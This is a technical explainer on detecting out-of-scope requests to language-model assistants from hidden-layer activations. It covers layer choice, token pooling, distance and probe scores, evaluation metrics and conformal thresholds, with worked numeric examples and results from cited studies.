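# Which hidden layers of a language model best separate in-scope from out-of-scope inputs, and what final-layer detectors miss

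## In-scope inputs, out-of-scope inputs and the layers of a language model

Out-of-scope detection means recognising, before a system answers, that a request lies outside what the system is meant to do. In systems built on a large language model, detectors usually use either the probabilities of the model's possible outputs or the final layer's internal vectors, from which the model computes those probabilities. Several studies find that vectors from earlier layers, often the middle ones, separate in-scope from out-of-scope requests better.

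*SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) motivates its detector with the example of an online shop's assistant that handles order tracking and returns. Suppose three customers write to it.

- "Where is the parcel I ordered on Monday?"
- "How much ibuprofen can I give a six-year-old?"
- "Can you send the parcel I ordered on Monday to my office instead?"

The first request is in scope. The second is far out of scope because it shares neither topic nor vocabulary with the shop's business. The third is near out of scope because it closely resembles the first but asks for a change of address, which this assistant cannot make. The operator would like to reject or reroute the last two before the model generates anything, because generation uses compute and the answer may be unreliable.

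The ibuprofen question is ordinary text. The web pages used to train language models contain many questions like it, quite possibly more than they contain about parcels. The operator sets the boundary of the service, usually long after training has ended, and that boundary need not match what was common or rare in the training data. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, note that broad web training has blurred the older idea of an input unlike the training data. They define the task as deciding whether an agent with scope S should handle a request x. Most papers still call this out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, where the distribution is now that of the in-scope requests.

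A model's ability to answer a request is a poor guide to whether it should. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) cites shopping bots that give coding advice as an example. In the paper's experiments, a system prompt telling the model to refuse everything except its task was not enough to stop it from answering other requests.

Papers differ on which out-of-scope inputs count as "near" to in-scope ones. *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?* (Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2021) limits the term to requests within the same service. Asking a banking system for an online TV show is out of domain, while asking it for a banking service that it does not offer is in domain but still out of scope. Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on five examples per intent (what the user wants done) and rejected queries on which the classifier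 had low confidence. With RoBERTa, this caught 97% of the out-of-domain queries in the banking test and 78% of the in-domain but out-of-scope ones, at the same accuracy on in-scope queries. Li and colleagues use "near" more loosely and count banking queries as near to a travel assistant, although Zhang's definition would place them in another domain. Because definitions differ, it helps to check the example requests behind a "near" result before comparing it with another.

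### Changes of meaning and changes of style

Now let a fourth customer write "yo wheres my parcel from monday". This may look unlike anything in the shop's sample of past requests, and yet it is in scope. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, give the distinction a formal shape. They split the representation of an input into two parts,

$$\phi(x) = [\phi_s(x);\ \phi_b(x)],$$

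where the semantic features $\phi_s$ vary with the label $y$ that the system has to predict, and the background features $\phi_b$ do not, so that $p(\phi_b \mid y) = p(\phi_b)$. A semantic shift changes the first part, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers. A background shift changes the second. Film reviews and book reviews praise their subjects in much the same words, while "movie" gives way to "book". Newer papers often say covariate shift for a change in the inputs that leaves the relation between input and label alone; *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) is one.

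The two shifts call for different detectors. Arora and colleagues fine-tuned a RoBERTa classifier and a GPT-2 model on in-scope text, then compared the classifier's highest class probability with GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the tokens of a text. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.79 and perplexity 0.60 when the out-of-scope texts were news items from unseen categories. With film reviews in scope and Yelp reviews of businesses out of scope, the classifier fell to 0.58 and perplexity rose to 0.99. They argue that the class probabilities don't reflect background features because those features carry no information about the label. A larger RoBERTa narrowed the gap on one such pair of datasets, perhaps because it picks up some background features.

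The film-review classifier labelled 94.4% of the Yelp reviews correctly, slightly more than the 93.8% it managed on film reviews. Perplexity was therefore excellent at flagging inputs that the classifier could handle. The equivalent for the shop assistant would be turning away customers who write in slang. Many benchmarks with far inputs change topic, task and style at once, so you cannot tell from a high score which change the detector responded to.

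Arora and colleagues treat their clean split as a simplification, since real shifts usually mix the two. They also exclude inputs meant for an entirely different task, reasoning that users generally know what a system is for. But people ask shopping bots coding questions, which suggests that this assumption holds less well for chat interfaces.

### From a request to a probability

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation inside a generative model in terms that most of the later work shares. A tokeniser first cuts the request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Where is the parcel I ordered on Monday?" becomes about nine tokens. A lookup table supplies a starting vector for each token. Every layer then adds to each token's vector, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream.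 A token's hidden state at a given layer is the value of its running sum after that layer.

Write $h_t^{\ell}$ for the hidden state of token $t$ after layer $\ell$. The layer makes two additions:

$$m_t^{\ell} = h_t^{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{\ell}(h_1^{\ell-1}, \ldots, h_t^{\ell-1}), \qquad h_t^{\ell} = m_t^{\ell} + \mathrm{FFN}^{\ell}(m_t^{\ell}).$$

The attention block (Attn) brings in information from earlier tokens by taking a weighted sum over them and the current token. The sum excludes later tokens, which is why such models are called causal. The feed-forward block (FFN) then transforms each position separately.

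After the last layer $L$, the model normalises the final token's state and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$, the unembedding, which has one row for every item in the vocabulary:

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_T^{L}), \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}(z).$$

The entries of $z$ are the logits, the raw scores, one for each possible next token. Softmax exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives each token's probability.

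The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so the nine-token parcel question would produce 288 hidden states. A detector may use a small classifier trained on some of these states (a probe) or measure how far they lie from those of in-scope examples (a distance score). Both methods require choosing a layer and a token.

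### Two things called the final layer

Papers use "final layer" for both the last hidden states $h^{L}$ and the step that turns them into logits. For example, *Language-Switching Triggers* places the unembedding "at the final layer". Li and colleagues distinguish final outputs from final-layer representations, which differ enough to matter.

Zhang and colleagues' classifier computes a hidden vector $h$ of 768 numbers for each query and obtains class probabilities as $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b)$, with one row of $W$ per intent. Their banking test has ten in-scope intents, so $W$ has ten rows, and $h$ can move along at least 758 independent directions without changing any logit. If the evidence that a query is out of scope lies along those directions, a probe or a distance score on $h$ can find it, but a detector that uses only the logits cannot.

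In a generative model the vocabulary is normally much larger than the hidden state, so the logits as a whole need not lose as much information. Most of the loss comes from the detector, which may keep only one number out of tens of thousands, such as the largest probability. The normalisation before the unembedding also rescales the hidden state to a standard size, so two states that point the same way but differ in length give practically the same logits. A detector on the last hidden layer can use that length if it takes the state before normalisation.

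### One vector for a whole request

Most detectors need a single vector per request, but a layer produces one per token. The simplest choice is the last token's state, which in a causal model is the only one that can depend on the whole input. Li and colleagues use it at every layer. Even if the last token is only a question mark, its state can contain information that the attention blocks have carried over from earlier words, though nothing guarantees that the topic or intent survives. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) treats the last token as a bottleneck and finds that embeddings taken from it get sharply worse as texts grow longer. This matters less for service requests, which are about ten words long in the common test sets.

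The main alternative is mean pooling, which averages the token states, $\bar h^{\ell} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t h_t^{\ell}$. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) points out that each of these states is computed from only a prefix of the input. The third customer's request is a problem because of the words "to my office instead", which cannot affect the states of the nine tokens up to "Monday", and those nine make up most of the average. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) makes the same point more generally, that the mean dilutes a signal that is active in only a few tokens.

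Averaging over tokens can also erase a difference between in-scope and out-of-scope texts, a problem that *AP-OOD* (2026) tries to fix. Suppose that in some coordinate half the tokens of every in-scope text have the value +1 and half have −1, while every token of an out-of-scope text has 0. Any single token is enough to tell the two kinds of text apart, but both have a mean of 0 in that coordinate.

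The measurements do not settle which choice is best. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared readings of sentiment in three models and found mean pooling ahead of the last token by 0.006 to 0.015 on the same 0-to-1 scale, which was not statistically significant. Scoring every token and keeping the highest score did worse in every case. In *Measuring Concept Content*, the last token worked best for classifying sentences on environmental matters, while a form of max pooling (taking the largest value in each coordinate) worked best for social and governance matters. Shaheen and Mendelson found averages more stable than the last token, but they averaged sparse codes that a second network computes from the hidden states. Yunis and colleagues averaged the hidden states themselves, leaving out the first position because its unusually large values could dominate the average.

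When two papers disagree about the best layer, they may also have pooled the tokens differently, so an effect of pooling can be mistaken for an effect of depth.

### The recurring datasets

Four collections of English text come up again and again.

- CLINC150, from Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, holds 22,500 short queries to a digital assistant, covering 150 intents in ten domains, and 1,200 out-of-scope queries such as "how are my sports teams doing".
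- Banking77, from Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders*, holds 13,083 customer queries to a bank under 77 intents, some of which overlap (a top-up that failed, a top-up that went through and was then reversed).
- SST-2 consists of short film-review texts with a positive or negative label.
- 20 Newsgroups consists of posts to internet discussion groups, sorted by topic.

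SST-2 and 20 Newsgroups usually supply the in-scope inputs for a far test, and an unrelated dataset supplies the out-of-scope ones. Banking77 has no out-of-scope queries of its own, so researchers create a hard near test by holding back some of its 77 intents and treating those as unsupported. Li and colleagues hold back 39 intents, and Zhang and colleagues hold back 27.

How close CLINC150's out-of-scope queries are to its in-scope ones depends on which domains count as in scope. Larson and colleagues describe the out-of-scope queries as similar in style to the in-scope ones and often similar in topic, which is fair for an assistant that covers all ten domains. Zhang and colleagues checked 100 of those queries against single domains and found that four related to banking and none to credit cards, so nearly all of them are far from what a bank's assistant would cover.

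### AUROC and FPR@95

A detector gives each request a score, and a higher score means more likely out of scope. Suppose it has scored ten requests:

| Request type | Scores |
|---|---|
| In scope | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.60 |
| Out of scope | 0.35, 0.50, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random out-of-scope request scores higher than a random in-scope one. There are 25 such pairs here. The out-of-scope request at 0.35 scores below the in-scope ones at 0.40 and 0.60, and the out-of-scope request at 0.50 scores below the in-scope one at 0.60. The other 22 pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 22/25, or 0.88. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means that in-scope requests tend to score higher than out-of-scope ones. When Arora and colleagues tested perplexity on examples padded with five repeats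 of "and true is true", the AUROC was 0.196, because repetition is very easy for a language model to predict.

FPR@95 is the share of in-scope requests that the detector wrongly rejects when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the out-of-scope ones. With only five out-of-scope requests, 95% means all five, so the threshold has to come down to 0.35. The in-scope requests at 0.40 and 0.60 then go too, and FPR@95 is 40%. (Papers that count in-scope inputs as the positives report the reverse quantity under the same name.)

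FPR@95 is a much harsher measure than AUROC. If the out-of-scope request at 0.35 had scored 0.05 instead, AUROC would fall only to 0.76, but FPR@95 would rise to 100%. Real detectors show the same gap. When Li and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B with CLINC150's banking queries in scope, one distance score reached an AUROC of 0.80, but its FPR@95 was 96%. A bank using that score would have had to reject nearly all legitimate requests to catch 95% of unsupported ones.

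## How a hidden layer is turned into a detector

Building a detector on hidden states requires choosing a layer, a score for how unusual a vector at that layer is, and a threshold on the score (*Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection*, 2023). The language model stays frozen, and the operator fits only a small separate component, often a few thousand numbers.

### From stored vectors to a decision

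For the shop assistant, the work would go roughly like this.

1. Collect past requests that the assistant should handle and, if the score needs them, some that it should not.
2. Run each request through the frozen model once and store one vector per layer, for instance the last token's state.
3. Fit the score on part of the stored vectors, layer by layer, and keep one layer (a later section covers how to pick it).
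4. Score some in-scope requests that played no part in the fitting, and set the threshold $\tau$ from those scores.
5. When a new request $x$ arrives, compute its score $S(x)$ at the chosen layer and reject the request if $S(x) > \tau$.

These steps take little storage or computing time. Storing 32 layers of 4,096 numbers for each of ten thousand requests takes about 2.6 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, used 5,000 examples to test a probe at every layer of a model, which took about 30 seconds on one GPU. Their probes detect false answers rather than out-of-scope requests, but the method is the same. At run time, Li and colleagues measured 9.6 milliseconds for the base model's forward pass and 9.8 with a probe attached. A detector on a middle layer could in principle save time, because the model could stop at that layer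 when the detector rejects a request.

Li and colleagues kept the data for these steps separate. They used 70% of their in-scope examples for fitting, 10% for setting the threshold and 20% for testing. They split a development set of out-of-scope examples 70/30 between fitting the probe and choosing the layer, and did not use the final test inputs until they had fixed everything else.

### Scores that need out-of-scope examples

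Write $z$ for the vector that request $x$ produces at the chosen layer. A logistic probe takes a weighted sum of its entries and squashes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

$$S_{\text{log}}(x) = \sigma(w^\top z + b), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}.$$

Fitting the probe means choosing the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i \log S_{\text{log}}(x_i) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-S_{\text{log}}(x_i)\big)\Big] + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

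where $y_i$ is 1 for an out-of-scope example and 0 for an in-scope one. The last term is a penalty on large weights. Geometrically, the probe places a flat boundary in hidden space, with mostly in-scope states on one side and mostly out-of-scope states on the other.

A cruder alternative is to draw a line from the in-scope mean to the out-of-scope mean and measure how far along it a new vector lies:

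$$S_{\text{dir}}(x) = d^\top(z-\mu_{\text{in}}), \qquad d = \frac{\mu_{\text{out}}-\mu_{\text{in}}}{\lVert\mu_{\text{out}}-\mu_{\text{in}}\rVert}.$$

This difference-of-means direction needs only two averages, so it is hard to overfit. But if in-scope states vary a lot along $d$ for reasons unrelated to scope, the two groups overlap. Fisher's linear discriminant corrects for this by using the direction $\Sigma_W^{-1}(\mu_{\text{out}}-\mu_{\text{in}})$, where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the groups. The inverse gives less weight to directions in which states vary a lot within each group. A logistic probe can learn a similar correction from the examples.

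Correcting for covariance can make a large difference. With CLINC150's travel queries in scope, Li and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.81 from the mean-difference direction and 1.00 from the logistic probe, each at the layer selected for that method. With film reviews in scope and far out-of-scope inputs, both were close to 1. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the raw mean difference averaged 0.834 across three models and three datasets, and a well-regularised logistic probe averaged 0.952. Fisher's discriminant with a regularised covariance reached 0.920, so correcting for covariance closed about 73% of the gap.

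Both scores depend on the out-of-scope examples used to fit them. In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) preferred methods that don't need such examples, because people phrase unsupported requests in so many ways that collecting them takes a lot of time and labour. The examples collected may also be unlike the out-of-scope inputs that arrive later. In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained a probe to separate in-scope newsgroup posts from short factual questions, then tested it with sentence pairs from an inference dataset as the out-of-scope inputs. The probe scored 0.75 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.19 across five random seeds. A distance score at the same layer, fitted without the questions, reached 0.84 with a standard deviation of 0.02.

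### Scores fitted on in-scope examples alone

The distance score in that test was the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a vector lies from the in-scope mean in units of the in-scope spread. Podolskiy and colleagues use the squared form and take the nearest class:

$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_{c}\,(z-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu_c).$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the mean of the in-scope examples with intent $c$, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of all in-scope examples around their own intent's mean. To count as in-scope, a request about a late parcel only has to be close to the parcel-tracking examples, not to the average of all in-scope examples. Without intent labels, one can use a single mean and covariance for all in-scope data. Taking the square root doesn't change how inputs are ranked, so AUROC stays the same.

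A second family compares the new vector with individual stored examples. The cosine score uses only the most similar one:

$$S_{\text{cos}}(x) = -\max_i \frac{z^\top z_i}{\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert z_i\rVert}.$$

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, instead scale every vector to length 1, so that $u = z/\lVert z\rVert$, and measure the distance to the $k$-th nearest in-scope example:

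$$S_{k\text{NN}}(x) = \lVert u-u_{(k)}\rVert.$$

For vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals $2-2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them, so the two scores rank requests identically when $k=1$. A larger $k$ protects against a single stray or mislabelled example that lies near an out-of-scope request. Sun and colleagues used $k=50$ for a task with ten classes and $k=200$ for one with a hundred, both with 50,000 training images.

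Principal component analysis (PCA) suits the case where in-scope states vary mostly along a few directions. Collect the $q$ directions of greatest in-scope variance as the columns of a matrix $U_q$, project the new vector onto them, and measure what the projection leaves out:

$$S_{\text{PCA}}(x) = \big\lVert (z-\mu) - U_qU_q^\top(z-\mu)\big\rVert^2.$$

*Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes this reconstruction error as the standard PCA detector. Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo applied it to image networks in *Subspace Modeling for Fast Out-Of-Distribution and Anomaly Detection* (2022). They used linear PCA on the networks' semantic features and added nonlinear, kernel-based versions to handle features from any layer. This suggests that a flat subspace may describe an earlier layer less well, though their work was on images.

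The nearest-neighbour scores make the weakest assumptions about shape. Mahalanobis distance fits an ellipsoid around each class, which is the right shape if the states follow a normal distribution. Sun and colleagues tested image features for normality, Lee and colleagues tested the hidden states of language models, and both rejected it. Mahalanobis distance still does better on some images. Sun and colleagues compared the two scores on an image classifier trained on ten classes, with thresholds that kept 95% of in-scope images. On average, the Mahalanobis detector let through 38% of out-of-scope images and the nearest-neighbour detector let through 29%. But for photographs of house numbers the figures were 9% and 28%, and for photographs of places they were 84% and 48%.

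Any of these scores stops being in-scope-only if researchers use out-of-scope data to fit or tune it. Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, fit one subspace to in-scope features and another to a set of outliers, and use the difference between the two reconstruction errors as the score. They also retrain the network. Researchers use out-of-scope data less obviously when they choose $k$, $q$ or the layer by checking performance on out-of-scope examples. Li and colleagues choose the layer this way, so even their Mahalanobis results at that layer depend partly on out-of-scope data.

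A related problem affects their main comparison, which sets a logistic probe at a selected layer against standard detectors at the final layer or the output. The probe learns from out-of-scope examples, which the distance scores don't use. Any gap between the probe and the distance scores therefore reflects supervision and the scoring formula as well as the layer.

### A worked example in two dimensions

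Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, and in-scope states followed a normal distribution with mean $(0,0)$, standard deviations 3 and 0.5, and no correlation. The cloud of states is then long and flat. Take two new points, $(3,0)$ and $(0,2)$. In ordinary Euclidean terms $(0,2)$ is nearer to the mean, at a distance of 2 rather than 3. The squared Mahalanobis distances are

$$\frac{3^2}{3^2}+\frac{0^2}{0.5^2} = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0^2}{3^2}+\frac{2^2}{0.5^2} = 16,$$

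so the distances are 1 and 4. A value of 3 on the first axis is unremarkable, while a value of 2 on the second is four standard deviations out.

Now suppose the operator has collected some out-of-scope examples that cluster around $(6,0)$. The mean-difference direction is then $(1,0)$, so the score is the first coordinate. The point $(0,2)$ scores 0, the same as the in-scope mean. A logistic probe would do no better if the two clusters had the same spread, because the second coordinate would not help separate the training examples.

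Mahalanobis distance is not always better, as the point $(6,0)$ shows. In the table, each score's threshold is the value that 5% of in-scope states exceed, and rejected points are in bold.

| Score | Needs out-of-scope examples | Threshold | (3, 0) | (0, 2) | (6, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | yes | 4.93 | 3 | 0 | **6** |
| Mahalanobis distance | no | 2.45 | 1 | **4** | 2 |
| PCA error, one direction kept | no | 0.96 | 0 | **4** | 0 |

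The point $(6,0)$ is only two standard deviations out along the long axis, so Mahalanobis distance accepts it. PCA keeps the long axis, so the point's error is zero, as it would be for $(600,0)$. The mean-difference score rejects $(6,0)$ because the operator's out-of-scope examples lie on that side of the cloud. Scores fitted only to in-scope examples detect departures from the usual spread in any direction, but are less sensitive to each one. Supervised scores are most sensitive to the differences present in their training examples.

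Cosine similarity would fail on this example. The in-scope cloud surrounds the origin, so among a thousand in-scope states a few would point almost exactly towards $(0,2)$, and cosine similarity does not account for their much shorter length. Subtracting the mean from real hidden states before measuring angles can cause the same problem. Shen and colleagues scale their vectors to length 1 first, then subtract the mean and measure reconstruction error instead of angles.

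### Covariance in thousands of dimensions

Describing the spread takes three numbers in two dimensions (two variances and a covariance) and 8,390,656 in 4,096 dimensions. An estimate from $n$ examples also has variance in at most $n-1$ directions. One domain of CLINC150 has about 2,250 queries, so in 4,096 dimensions at least 1,847 directions would appear to have no in-scope variation. The inverse $\Sigma^{-1}$ then doesn't exist, because computing it would require dividing by zero.

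More data removes the zeros, but the smallest of thousands of estimated variances still tend to be too small by chance, and inverting them produces very large weights. If a direction has a true variance of 0.25 and the estimate is 0.01, an in-scope request one standard deviation from the mean appears to be five away. Sun and colleagues give this numerical instability as a reason to prefer nearest neighbours.

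The covariance matrices are also large. Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022) point out in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* that inverting a matrix takes on the order of $d^3$ operations in $d$ dimensions, and that using a separate matrix for each class can become a burden as the number of classes grows. At 4,096 dimensions and four bytes per number, 150 matrices would take up about 10 gigabytes. Podolskiy and colleagues avoid this by sharing one covariance matrix across intents, which also lets every in-scope example contribute to the same estimate.

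Colombo and colleagues avoid the covariance altogether. They draw random directions $u_k$, work out for each direction the share $p_k$ of in-scope examples that lie on one side of the new vector, and average the smaller share:

$$D(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\min\{p_k,\ 1-p_k\}.$$

A vector deep inside the cloud of in-scope examples has many of them on both sides in most directions, so a low $D$ suggests an out-of-scope input.

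The more common remedy is regularisation, which means adding a deliberate bias to steady the estimate. For a covariance matrix this often takes the form of shrinkage towards a sphere,

$$\Sigma_\gamma = (1-\gamma)\,\hat\Sigma + \gamma\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma)}{d}\,I,$$

where the fraction multiplying $I$ is the average variance. In the two-dimensional example that average is 4.625. Setting $\gamma = 0.1$ barely moves the distance of $(3,0)$ but brings $(0,2)$ down from 4 to 2.4. With $\gamma = 1$ only a rescaled Euclidean distance remains, and $(3,0)$ becomes the more distant of the two. Shrinkage therefore suppresses noise in the low-variance directions and whatever real signal they carry.

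How much signal the low-variance directions carry seems to depend on the task. *MaRS* (2026) examined the part of feature space left over after PCA and found that, relative to in-scope images, medical images from an unfamiliar source deviated 1.64 times as strongly in its low-variance directions as in its high-variance ones. This favours keeping $\Sigma^{-1}$ over using a plain Euclidean norm. But when Lee and colleagues rescaled every direction of their hidden states to equal variance before fitting a probe, AUROC dropped from 0.952 to 0.790, which they attribute to amplified noise. I don't expect one setting of $\gamma$ to suit every layer and service.

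The penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ plays the same role for a logistic probe. When there are more dimensions than examples, some choice of weights can almost always separate the training examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. The penalty favours small weights, which limits how far the probe can fit chance patterns in the training examples. In tests on instruction-tuned models, Lee and colleagues raised AUROC at the best layer from 0.935 to 0.957 just by using a much stronger penalty. On base models, their middle-layer probe beat their last-layer probe by about as much (0.941 against 0.918). If the penalty is poorly chosen, a fitting problem can therefore look like a difference between layers.

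### Setting the threshold from in-scope requests

A score only becomes a detector once it has a threshold. The operator of the shop assistant may know little about future out-of-scope requests but can decide how many good customers it is willing to turn away, say 5%. Split-conformal calibration turns that budget into a threshold. Take $n$ in-scope requests that played no part in fitting the score or choosing the layer, sort their scores from lowest to highest, and set

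$$\tau = S_{(k)}, \qquad k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon)\rceil,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the budget and $S_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest score. The detector rejects anything above $\tau$.

With 99 calibration requests and a 5% budget, $k = 100\times 0.95 = 95$. The threshold is the 95th smallest score, and four calibration scores lie above it. A new in-scope request brings the total to 100 scores. If nothing distinguishes this request from the others, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. The detector rejects it only if its score is among the five highest, so the probability of a false rejection is exactly 5%, provided that no scores tie. This holds regardless of the shape of the score's distribution or the quality of the score. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) stresses that the result is exact for finite samples.

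In general, the false-rejection probability is at most $\varepsilon$. It is also at least $\varepsilon - 1/(n+1)$, by the bounds in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023), so the rule isn't needlessly lenient. Li and colleagues state an upper limit of $\varepsilon + 1/(n+1)$, which would be 6% here. This limit is correct but looser than necessary for the standard quantile they describe. The calibration set also has a minimum size, because $k$ cannot exceed $n$ (*Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, 2023). A 5% budget needs at least 19 requests, and a 1% budget needs at least 99.

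The calculation assumes that the calibration scores and the new score are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from the same stream of customers satisfy this assumption, but it probably fails when some requests come from before a product launch and others from after it. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) extends the guarantee to some non-exchangeable data by adding an allowance $\eta$ to the budget. Reusing the fitting data for calibration also breaks the assumption, because a score is usually better on the examples used to fit it.

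The calibration requests must also all be in scope. Suppose five of the 99 are medical questions that nobody noticed, and they have the five highest scores. The 95th smallest score then belongs to one of them, so the detector will let through any medical question that scores no higher.

Even when the assumptions hold, the 5% is an average over possible calibration sets. Bates, Candès and colleagues emphasise in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) that an operator has only one set and may be unlucky with it. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the distribution of the long-run false-rejection rate across calibration sets, from which the spread can be calculated. With 99 calibration requests and a 5% budget, the rate follows a Beta(5, 95) distribution and falls between about 2% and 9% for nine sets in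 ten. With 999 requests, the range narrows to roughly 4% to 6%. Bates and colleagues also construct stricter thresholds that stay within the budget for, say, 90% of calibration sets, though these can catch fewer outliers.

Li and colleagues' figures vary similarly. With a 5% budget, their detector wrongly rejected 4.0% of film reviews and 4.5% of newsgroup posts, but 8.6% of CLINC150's banking queries and 1.1% of its travel queries. Chance variation in small calibration and test sets can explain at least part of these differences.

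An average over all in-scope requests can also hide poor results for one group. If 5% of the shop's customers write in slang, a detector could reject all of them and no other customers, and still stay within its limit on false rejections. *A Gentle Introduction* describes one remedy, calibrating separately for each group, which requires knowing the groups in advance.

The budget does not measure how many out-of-scope requests the detector catches. In the newsgroup test above, Mahalanobis distance had a higher AUROC than the probe (0.84 against 0.75), but at the threshold for a 5% budget it rejected none of the out-of-scope inputs, while the probe rejected 40%. This can happen when some in-scope inputs score higher than every out-of-scope input. If a tenth of in-scope posts did so and the rest scored lower than every out-of-scope input, AUROC would be 0.90, but the threshold would fall within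 that top tenth and no out-of-scope input would reach it. When a paper reports the rejection rate at the threshold, it therefore helps to consider it alongside AUROC.

### What a successful probe shows

If a logistic probe separates held-out requests well, a weighted sum of that layer's activations can extract information about whether a request is in scope. The model may not use that information. For example, the shop assistant's hidden state may make it easy to tell a question about ibuprofen from a question about a parcel, even though the model answers both. This doesn't affect a detector that sits outside the model, but it matters for explaining why the model refuses some requests and answers others.

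To learn whether a model uses a direction, researchers change the hidden state along it and watch the output. Lee and colleagues did this with their hallucination direction at layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B, using ten random directions for comparison. Strengthening the direction made the model's answers less truthful, and removing it made them more truthful. This is evidence that Qwen2.5-7B uses that direction, but the experiment would have to be repeated on a direction that separates in-scope from out-of-scope inputs before drawing the same conclusion about it.

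They also found that removing the mean-difference direction from the hidden states lowered linear detection to an AUROC of 0.499, and they conclude that the direction is necessary. The result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because removing the direction makes the two group means equal, and the logistic loss is then lowest when all the weights are zero. Detection would fall in the same way for any two groups of vectors, whatever the model does with them.

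A probe may also succeed because the two sets of examples differ in something irrelevant, such as length or punctuation. Lee and colleagues checked for this by classifying on length alone, which gave AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.61, far below their probes. They also trained on random labels and got chance performance on held-out data, so memorisation doesn't explain the result. Their direction still depended heavily on how they had built the examples. The direction learned from ready-made pairs of true and false answers scored 0.477, about chance, on answers that the model had written itself, and it was almost at right angles to the direction learned from the model's own answers.

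A probe's failure to detect an out-of-scope input also doesn't show that the layer lacks the information to detect it. In the two-dimensional example, a probe trained on the cluster at $(6,0)$ does not flag $(0,2)$ as unusual, although that point is four standard deviations from the in-scope mean in the same hidden states.

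## Layer-by-layer results in fine-tuned text classifiers

The older evidence on layers comes from text classifiers built on BERT and related encoders. In an encoder, a token's hidden state can depend on later tokens as well as earlier ones. BERT places a special token at the start of every text, and that token's hidden state usually represents the whole text. To make a classifier, researchers add a small output layer and train the entire network on labelled in-scope examples, which for the shop assistant would be past requests sorted by intent. This fine-tuning changes the hidden states, so the results may not carry over to a frozen model.

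### One classifier, 24 layers

In *VI-OOD*, Zhan, Liu and Wu (2024) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a 24-layer encoder, to tell positive from negative film reviews in SST-2. They used posts from 20 Newsgroups as out-of-scope inputs and computed four scores at every layer. Two were distance scores, Mahalanobis distance and cosine similarity. The other two, softmax confidence (the highest class probability) and the energy score (the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits), normally use the classifier's output.

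All four scores worked best in the middle of the network, between layers 9 and 13 of layers numbered 0 to 23, and did worse at the last layer. Softmax confidence did very well around layer 13 but fell sharply by layer 23. The scores performed about equally well in the middle layers, so on this test the choice of score mattered mainly at the end of the network.

The curve covers only one pair of datasets, which is easy to separate because topic, length and style all differ. The pattern may not carry over to near requests, such as the one to redirect a parcel. Zhan and colleagues observed in preliminary experiments that a layer's effect varied with the in-scope dataset, so their method learns a weight for each layer instead of using a fixed combination.

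The paper also does not specify how softmax confidence is computed at layer 13. The output layer was trained on the states of layer 23, and it could be applied unchanged to layer 13 or replaced with a new one trained there. If each layer has its own output layer, the drop between layers 13 and 23 would come from comparing different classifiers.

### More than 180 pairs of datasets

*Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* tested the claim about layers much more widely. Its benchmark, MILTOOD-C, contains 27 datasets in English, French, Spanish and German, with 2 to 150 classes each. The researchers fine-tuned six encoders from the BERT and RoBERTa families. For each pair of datasets in the same language, they trained a classifier on one and treated the other as out of scope. In one pair, Banking77's customer queries are in scope and film reviews are out of scope.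 They left out cross-language pairs because every method detected a change of language easily.

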